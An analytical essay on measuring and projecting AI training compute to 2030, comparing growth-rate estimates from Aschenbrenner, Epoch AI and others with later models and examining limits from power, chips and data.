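# Extrapolating AI compute, algorithmic progress and state involvement to the late 2020s

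## How a trend in AI inputs is measured and projected

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from the resources used to develop it. Developers train a large AI model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the number used for the largest models has multiplied by four or five every year for more than a decade. Extending that growth for a few more years gives an estimate of the computing used to train a future model. Forecasters may then try to predict from it what the model could do, who would pay for it, and whether governments would leave it in private hands.

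The best-known forecasts of this kind came out between June 2024 and September 2025. *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a series of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote after leaving the AI company OpenAI. He added up growth in computing power, gains in training efficiency and gains from techniques that make a trained model more useful. He concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and he expected some form of US government project by 2027 or 2028.

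In August 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps databases on AI, examined four physical limits on the growth of training runs (electric power, chip production, data and delays inside the computation). It judged that runs about 10,000 times the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, would likely be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates current trends. If those trends continue, the largest models of 2030 would require 1,000 times the computing of the largest in 2025, and investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

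In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues wrote a scenario with specific dates, drawing on trend extrapolation, war games and about 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task during 2027. In a note added that November, they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

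### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. People write these totals in scientific notation, where 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP, an amount of work, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed.

For language models there is a simple rule of thumb, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so that step costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, and this costs about twice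 as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the product of these two numbers by six gives 3.15e23 FLOP, and the table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 3.14e23. The rule leaves out the attention operation, by which a model relates tokens to one another. OpenAI also left it out of its own count in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, because it typically took less than 10% of the total.

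Researchers still use the formula, with one adjustment. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula counts only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies this version to a range of open models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7e24 FLOP. That is more than five times GPT-3's compute for a model less than a twentieth of its size, so a larger model does not necessarily take more compute to train.

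The other main method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, puts that share at 30 to 50% for typical large runs. The two methods can be used to check each other. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, Epoch AI gets 3.8e25 FLOP from the parameters and the data. Meta trained it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format, so the cluster could have done at most 1.0e26 FLOP in that time. The two figures agree if the chips ran at 38% of their peak, which is within the typical range.

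GPT-4's compute can't be checked this way, because its size and training data are not public. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1e25 FLOP is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. In its documentation, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as the example of its least precise grade of estimate, which has a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. That interval seems wider than the evidence for GPT-4 requires (Aschenbrenner quotes a range of 8e24 to 4e25), but the figure is still only an estimate.

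When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. In Epoch AI's own checks, these estimates were reasonably accurate, off by a factor of 2.2 on average. However, they cannot be used to show that compute predicts performance, because they are themselves derived from performance, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

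Published figures for training compute usually cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments that led up to it. A drop in these figures therefore need not mean that a company is using less compute. For example, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it, counting experiments.

### Counting the chips

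Forecasters measure the computing capacity of a company or country by counting its chips. Because chips differ in speed, they convert the count into H100-equivalents, so a chip that computes twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion depends on the measure of speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses peak operations per second in the 8-bit number format. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, uses total processing performance. Both measures suit training better than running finished models, where memory speed matters a good deal, so Dean uses memory bandwidth for that part of the analysis.

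According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second and the site runs at 40% of peak, it could repeat GPT-4's training in about ten hours. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the original run took 90 to 100 days.

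### Orders of magnitude and straight lines

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs, and an increase of about 3.2 times is half an OOM, because 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly ten. The unit is convenient because successive increases can be added instead of multiplied, so two years of growth at 0.5 OOM each make 1 OOM.

This is also why forecasters draw their graphs on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the vertical axis means ten times more. On an ordinary graph, a quantity that grows fivefold every year hugs the bottom and then shoots off the top. On a logarithmic one it climbs by the same distance every year, which is a straight line. In symbols, if a quantity starts at C₀ and multiplies by g each year, then after t years

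C = C₀ × gᵗ, and so log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

The slope of the line, log₁₀ g, is the growth rate in OOMs per year. A doubling is 0.301 OOM, so dividing 0.301 by the slope gives the doubling time in years.

| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 3.2× | 0.50 | 7.2 months |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

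The 3.2× and 5× rows matter most here. In the essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner put the growth of training compute at about 0.5 OOM, or 3.2×, a year. Epoch AI's current figure for leading language models since 2020 is 5× a year, which looks only slightly higher when expressed as 0.7 OOM.

### A projection worked through

GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with 2.1e25 FLOP, can serve as the starting point for projecting the size of the largest training run at the end of 2027, about 4.8 years later.

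- At 0.5 OOM a year, growth comes to 4.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 OOMs, a factor of about 250. The result is 5e27 FLOP.
- At 0.7 OOM a year, growth comes to 4.8 × 0.7 = 3.36 OOMs, a factor of about 2,300. The result is 5e28 FLOP.

So a difference of 0.2 in the slope becomes roughly a tenfold difference in the forecast. For comparison, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5e26 FLOP. The lower projection calls for a run ten times that size by the end of 2027, and the higher one for a run nearly a hundred times that size. (Developers disclose little about their newest models, so larger runs may already exist.)

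For a forecast several years out, the slope deserves most of the scrutiny, because an error in the slope grows over time while an error in the starting point stays the same size. If GPT-4 really took 8e24 FLOP, or 4e25, the 0.5-OOM projection for 2027 shifts down to 2e27 or up to 1e28, and that fivefold spread is the same in every later year. The difference between 0.5 and 0.7 OOM a year is a factor of only 1.6 after one year, but it reaches 9 by the end of 2027 and about 36 by the end of 2030.

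The slope depends on which models and years an analyst includes, and on whether the fit allows the growth rate to change. In a study of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It found that growth slowed after 2018 to 4.2× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6× to 4.9×. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go, from that fit because most of their compute went into simulated games. Including them lowered the recent rate to 3.3×. Projected from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of three. The confidence interval reflects the scatter of the data points and does not account for uncertainty about which models to include.

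### Has held, can continue, will continue

Three claims need separate evidence: that training compute has grown fivefold a year, that it can keep growing at that rate until 2030, and that it will. People often infer the second from the first, and the third from the second.

Epoch AI tested whether training compute had grown steadily by starting from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, and projecting steady growth to March 2023. Growth of 4× a year gave 1e25 FLOP and 5× gave 3e25, on either side of the 2e25 it estimates for GPT-4. This is good evidence that growth was steady, but it is not quite a successful forecast, because the growth rates came partly from the models they were used to predict. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got rates from 3.2× to 6.9× a year, depending on which models it included. Those rates imply between about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 falls within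 this ninefold range, which more fairly represents what a careful forecaster could have known in 2020.

Past data cannot settle whether growth can continue, because that depends on supply. Epoch AI's August 2024 study estimates how much power, how many chips and how much data a developer could obtain by 2030, and how large a training run each would allow. Epoch AI said that actual growth would depend on companies' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, a decision the study did not analyze thoroughly.

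The claim that a trend will continue therefore needs a further premise about what investors, companies and regulators choose to do. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* supplies one by treating continued growth as the default unless there is some obvious reason against it. The likeliest reasons it names are a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy, which would slow growth, and AI that automates much of the research, which would speed it up. This default seems hard to improve on for the next year or two, but it seems shakier over five years because the growth has to be paid for. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5× a year, or about 500-fold in five years, so each year requires a much larger investment than the last. Aschenbrenner is less careful to separate the claim that a trend has held from the claim that it will continue. When he writes "Trust the trendline",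 he infers the second from the first, though he also points to planned computing clusters and concedes that his error bars are large.

### Inputs and outcomes

Compute, money, chips and electricity are inputs. Companies choose how much of them to use, and outsiders can measure the amounts at least roughly. Model capabilities and governments' responses to them are outcomes. Predicting outcomes from an extrapolation of inputs requires an estimate of how the two are related, and that estimate has its own errors.

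Epoch AI connects compute to capability by arguing that once performance on a task starts to improve with scale, it usually keeps improving predictably. This gives a minimum for what future systems will do. Epoch AI declines to derive from this trend a date for AI that can match a skilled human at any cognitive task, because existing tests may miss the hardest parts of human work and nobody knows how much compute the rest would take. Aschenbrenner makes a bolder claim. He likens GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argues that an equal increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) should bring another jump of the same size. The increase in effective compute is measured in units, but the jump from preschooler to high-school student is an analogy, which he himself calls highly imperfect, and equal increases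 in effective compute need not produce equal jumps in capability.

There is no data series for government involvement that could be extended to 2027. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project is a judgement about how officials will react to the capabilities he infers from compute. That prediction could be right or wrong whether or not the compute forecast is accurate.

Outcomes can also feed back into inputs, and straight-line extrapolation is then no longer reliable. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they rely heavily on it only up to the end of 2026. After that, AI systems in their scenario speed up AI research, so they bend their trendlines upwards to match. Dean makes a similar distinction in the compute supplement. The estimates of chip production and ownership are largely independent of the scenario, but the estimates of how a leading company would use its chips, and what it would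 earn and spend, depend on AI progressing as fast as the scenario assumes.

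## The growth of training compute and where it leads by 2030

Estimates of how fast training compute grows have fallen substantially since the first well-known one. In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5× or 1.06 OOMs a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate would have put GPT-4 at nearly 3e26 FLOP, about 14 times Epoch AI's estimate. By the end of 2026, the largest run would have reached about 3e30 FLOP, over 3,000 times the largest one known.

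The early pace probably depended on idle hardware. Epoch AI finds it plausible that experiments before 2018 used much less computing than was available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Past roughly 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to get. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and it dates the slowdown only loosely, to between October 2016 and August 2019. OpenAI's series also made growth look faster than it was for more typical models, because it ended on AlphaGo Zero, one of the two Go-playing systems that distort the trend.

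Training compute for language models later went through a similar burst, growing faster than in the rest of the field while these models were catching up. Around mid-2020, growth for the ten largest slowed to about 5× a year. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes the same change at OpenAI, which got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by moving from a small experiment to a whole data centre, but had to build a new and much bigger cluster for GPT-4.

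| Estimate | Models and period | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs since 2012 | 11.5× | 1.06 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Notable models, 2010–2022 | 4× | 0.60 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 0.61 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time, 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 0.72 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Frontier systems, about 15 years | 3.2× | 0.50 |
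| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 |

Aschenbrenner's rate is lower than all the others, although he took it from Epoch AI's data, so the compute part of his forecast is more cautious than its source. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its current figure is 4× to 6× a year, and even the low end, 0.60 OOM a year, is above his rate. Compute also grew within individual companies, so the trend does not come merely from newcomers overtaking older firms. Up to May 2024, training compute for the largest models grew about 5× a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about 7× a year at Meta.

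### More chips, better chips, longer runs

Epoch AI attributes the growth to developers using more chips in parallel, better chips, and longer training runs. Across 38 leading language models with known training times, it found that run length has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. Dividing the 5× annual growth in training compute by 1.4× leaves 3.6× a year for growth in cluster speed. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of about 1.35×, and the rest has to come from spending more on chips.

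| Source of growth | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money spent on the cluster | 2.6× | 0.42 | 60% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.35× | 0.13 | 19% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 0.15 | 21% |
| All three together | 5× | 0.70 | 100% |

This split is approximate. Chips have become more expensive as well as faster, so the number of chips in a cluster has grown more slowly than the money spent on it. Epoch AI's newer figure for growth in performance per dollar, 1.49× a year since 2023, would shift about 0.04 OOM from the first row to the second. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of compute growth to longer runs, though for the period since 2018.

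Bigger clusters and longer runs both cost more, so the table implies that the cost of a training run rises by 2.6 × 1.4, or about 3.6×, a year. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5×. Growth in spending therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI likewise finds that higher spending accounts for most of the growth since 2010.

### Why runs should stop getting longer

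A company that starts a long training run commits itself to the methods it has on the first day, and to the chips it has already bought. Suppose it wants the best possible model on a fixed release date. It can start early and train for a long time, or wait and train for a shorter time with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor g each year, then a run of L years that ends on the release date is worth, up to a constant,

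L × g⁻ᴸ

This is largest when L = 1 / ln g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.35×, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Beyond that length, the extra training is worth less than the improvements the company would have gained by starting later.

The pace of new methods is both the most important input here and the least certain. Epoch AI's range for it is 2× to 6× a year, and that alone moves the best run length from about 12 months to just under 6. With all the uncertainties included, Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, run length reaches the central estimate in May 2027, but that date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

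OpenAI may already be close to the limit. It trained GPT-6 Astra for nearly eight months before releasing it in September 2026, according to approximate dates in *GPT 6*, an online tracking page. The first stage of training ran from around January to around July, and the last stage ended in late August.

When training runs stop getting longer, the compute used in the largest run would grow 3.6× a year (0.55 OOM) instead of 5×. Compounded to the end of 2030, this would make the largest run about 3.4 times smaller than the unbroken trend implies. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates a larger slowdown, from 4.8× a year overall to 3.2× for runs of fixed length. At those rates, the largest run of 2030 would be more than four times below trend. The 3.2× estimate is based on only 19 models, and its interval of 2.3× to 4.3× includes 3.6×.

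Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading one training run over several clusters. OpenAI spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that the model needed more compute than any one cluster had available (his remarks are excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model).

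For the trend to hold at 5× a year, though, the clusters themselves would have to grow that fast. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or only 3.3× a year. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock of AI computing has also grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. A single run can take a growing share of that stock for a while, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Still, a default of about 0.5 OOM a year after 2027 seems more sensible than 0.7. That would bring the trend down to roughly the rate Aschenbrenner assumed all along.

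### The projections for 2027 and 2030

Aschenbrenner thought it very likely that by the end of 2027 the largest training run would use 2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He considered 3 orders of magnitude plausible, on a cluster costing $100 billion or more. GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, so these runs would use about 2e27 and 2e28 FLOP.

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that physical limits would allow a training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030, which corresponds to growth of about 4× a year from GPT-4. *AI in 2030* instead extends a trend to project a thousandfold increase in training compute. Starting from Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, that increase would give 5e29 FLOP, somewhat more than Epoch AI had judged feasible a year earlier.

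The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a panel of experts writes for governments, gives a 3,000-fold increase in training compute by 2030. This matches five years of growth at 5× a year (5⁵ is 3,125). Such multiples are easy to misread because the resulting compute depends heavily on the starting point. A 3,000-fold increase on GPT-4 is 6e28 FLOP, while the same increase on Grok 4 is 1.5e30 FLOP, 25 times as much.

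### The forecasts against actual models

In June 2025 an independent auditor checked the numbers in *Situational Awareness* against public data. For training compute, the auditor drew a line from GPT-4 rising half an OOM a year and measured how far other models were above or below it. Grok 3, from xAI, was about 0.4 OOM above the line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was about 0.2 below it, GPT-4.5 about 0.5 below, and Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model still in training, almost 0.8 below. The auditor concluded that half an OOM a year was still plausible and that the forecasts as a whole were roughly on track.

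That verdict is fair, but the evidence for it is weak. Two years after GPT-4, compute growing at 0.5 OOM a year would be only 0.4 OOM behind compute growing at 0.7. The models' compute varied by more than 1 OOM, so the audit's data could hardly distinguish the two rates. The audit left out Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's reasoning models because nobody outside the companies could estimate their compute.

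The audit also suggested that Behemoth's total training compute might be two to six times higher once overheads such as optimiser updates are included. This seems wrong, because training updates the parameters only once per batch of millions of tokens, which adds almost nothing to the total.

GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem. The audit used 6.4e25 FLOP, a low-precision estimate from Epoch AI's list of large models that gives GPT-4.5 only three times GPT-4's compute. But Tootoonchian described the goal as another tenfold jump. If OpenAI achieved that in raw compute, GPT-4.5 took about 2e26 FLOP and was right on Aschenbrenner's line. Epoch AI later guessed that the model cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, at around $500 million, which would put its compute higher still.

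The largest known training run has grown slowly since then. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 3. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, took 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP.

The newest estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). The same figures put this at fifty million times the 18 quintillion for OpenAI's first GPT model, which multiplies out to 9e26.

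OpenAI's hardware disclosures allow a rough check of the 9e26 FLOP figure. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called Astra its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The run used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which peak at about 2.5e15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format. At 40% of peak, 100,000 of them would do 1.6e27 FLOP in six months. So 9e26 is plausible, though it could be low by a factor of two.

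The table below applies the audit's method to these newer models and adds a second line that grows 5× a year. A difference of +0.3 means twice the forecast, and −0.3 means half of it.

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | OOMs from the 0.5-OOM line | OOMs from the 5× line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
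| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9e26 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Only Grok 3 is on the faster line. From Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra, record training compute roughly doubled in a year and a half, whereas growth of 5× a year would have multiplied it by 12. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly since early 2025, or a company has done a much larger run without disclosing it, or both. Aschenbrenner's slower line has been more accurate, since Astra is close to it whether its training compute was 9e26 or 1.6e27.

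His forecast of 2 OOMs by the end of 2027 will therefore probably come true. Astra is already 1.6 OOMs above GPT-4, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for its successor. Using four times as many chips as Astra for the same time would give about 3.6e27 FLOP.

The 3-OOM version looks unlikely, because it needs another 23-fold increase in 16 months. The hardware may nearly be ready by then. Lee expects that a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to do over 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. An 8.6-month run at that rate would total 4e28 FLOP, but if it started at the end of 2027, it would not finish until well into 2028.

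At 5× a year from Astra, the largest training run would reach Epoch AI's 2e29 around January 2030. If run length stops growing in May 2027 and nothing makes up for it, the date slips to autumn 2030. At 0.5 OOM a year from now on, the largest run would be about 1.3e29 at the end of 2030 and would reach 2e29 in spring 2031. These dates are fairly close together, given how uncertain the starting point is. A 3,000-fold increase from Grok 4, however, would need growth well above 5× a year from Astra onwards.

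### Why the record is getting harder to read

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, compiled in mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only nine have high-precision estimates, and none of those nine models is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight entries have no figure. Disclosure has not improved since. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on dozens of tests but no parameter count, token count or compute total. The known record therefore depends heavily on xAI, which has released more information about its hardware than its rivals. A trend fitted to the models with usable estimates could miss a change at companies that don't disclose their compute.

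Training compute is also becoming harder to measure. Until recently, developers spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than on the post-training that follows. Post-training now includes large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. The usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token is a poor estimate for reinforcement learning, because the model generates many trial answers and does not learn equally from all of them. There is also no agreed way to count synthetic data. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include some of the large model's compute or none of it.

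GPT-5 is the clearest case of an extrapolation going wrong. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. OpenAI instead used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024. With these methods, a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older post-training.

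That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that doing so would have needed more experiments and more post-training data than OpenAI had, and that OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something soon. This explanation seems convincing, though Epoch AI is inferring it from outside the company and the tenfold saving is based on limited data.

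Epoch AI also predicted that the dip would be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and further scaling would then require a larger total budget. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. The estimates for GPT-6 Astra support this prediction.

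A dip like this one need not invalidate an extrapolation, but it makes it less useful for predicting when a particular model will appear. The trend also depends on which models are included. Most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even while the compute of the largest runs kept growing about 5× a year. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was not clearly better than rivals' leading models despite its size. GPT-6 Astra, at about 43 times GPT-4's compute, then closed most of the gap between the best-performing models and the largest runs within a year. A forecaster tracking only the best models would have seen compute nearly stagnate and then suddenly jump.

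Much of the compute not used for final training runs went into research. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 was for experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developers also use compute for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates each leading developer's total capacity across research, training and inference.

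Total spending on compute has not slowed comparably. It is growing about 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic. If each dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, their total compute is growing roughly 4.5× and 6× a year. The old trend for training runs lies between those rates. The largest known training run has grown slowly since early 2025, probably more because of how companies divide their compute than because of how much they can get.

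## Whether money, chips, power and data can keep up

Training runs can grow only as fast as developers can obtain their inputs. The table shows the range that Epoch AI's August 2024 study gives for each of the four physical limits. One of these, latency, is the unavoidable delay as data passes through a model.

| Constraint | What one run could have in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
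| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Nine months of training at most | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI combines these limits to get its overall figure of 2e29 FLOP, and power and chips matter most. But the ranges are wide. If the power available across several sites were at the low end of its range, the largest training run of 2030 would be 2e28 FLOP, only about 20 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

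### Electric power

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. To estimate how much power a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need, Epoch AI started from the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Each chip draws 700 watts, or 1,700 with its share of networking, cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

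Epoch AI thought a single site could have up to 5 GW by 2030. For a training run spread over several sites, it projected that US data centres would have 90 GW of capacity, with 30 GW left for AI after other uses. If the best-supplied company had a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would get 8 GW.

AI's power supply has since grown faster than this projection. Growth from 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 works out to 47% a year, which would have meant less than 10 GW by the end of 2026. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centres, most in the United States, with 15.7 GW for computing hardware alone. BloombergNEF counts another 23.1 GW of data-centre capacity under construction worldwide, including 15.9 GW in the United States.

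A single 5 GW site by the end of 2030 also looks attainable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware. Epoch AI found in September that the record had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but the sites now under construction imply slower growth. The largest of them, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That would be a doubling time of about 17 months, and at that pace the largest site would reach roughly 8 GW by the end of 2030.

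The energy efficiency of AI hardware has also improved faster than the 2024 study assumed, by roughly 40% a year rather than 28%, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Over six years, the faster rate would cut the power needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run from 6 GW to about 3.5 GW.

Announced plans are a poor guide to what companies will build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that only half of those will reach their planned power. That leaves a quarter of the planned total. Epoch AI's list of future sites should be discounted less because it includes only projects already under construction.

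The grid is usually the slowest part. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten. Epoch AI reported that new power plants in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection. These delays are a strong reason to generate power on site.

### Chips

A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The bottlenecks in making them come late in production, when TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Both this process, called advanced packaging, and the memory were in short supply in 2024. Silicon wafers for the processors were not scarce, since Epoch AI estimated that H100s would use only about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's relevant production line that year.

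Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100% annually, and each year's new chips to be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these increases would multiply the computing power produced each year by 1.9 to 2.9. In the median case, a single training run in 2030 could use 100 million H100-equivalents and reach 9e29 FLOP.

Actual growth is in the upper half of that range. By Epoch AI's November 2026 count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Supply can also jump. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's own AI chips doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents.

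The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. If sales kept growing 2.5× a year, the total would pass 2 billion by the end of 2030. A training run using a quarter of them would have over 500 million, more than the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range. Manufacturing therefore now looks less likely to be the limit, as long as someone can pay for the chips.

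### Data

Data limits a run because a larger model needs more text to learn from. Under the Chinchilla rule, which comes from DeepMind research in 2022, a developer gets the most from a fixed amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting this into the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Ten times the data supports a hundred times the compute. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are removed, enough for a training run of about 8e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens.

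The shortage could come sooner, because the 8e28 figure is based on the whole web, much of which is junk. FineWeb, a widely used public dataset, kept only about 15% of the text its makers started with. If developers kept 20%, they would have 100 trillion tokens, and one pass through them would support only 3e27 FLOP, about three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. Even at 100 tokens per parameter, the whole unfiltered web would support a training run of only 1.5e28 FLOP.

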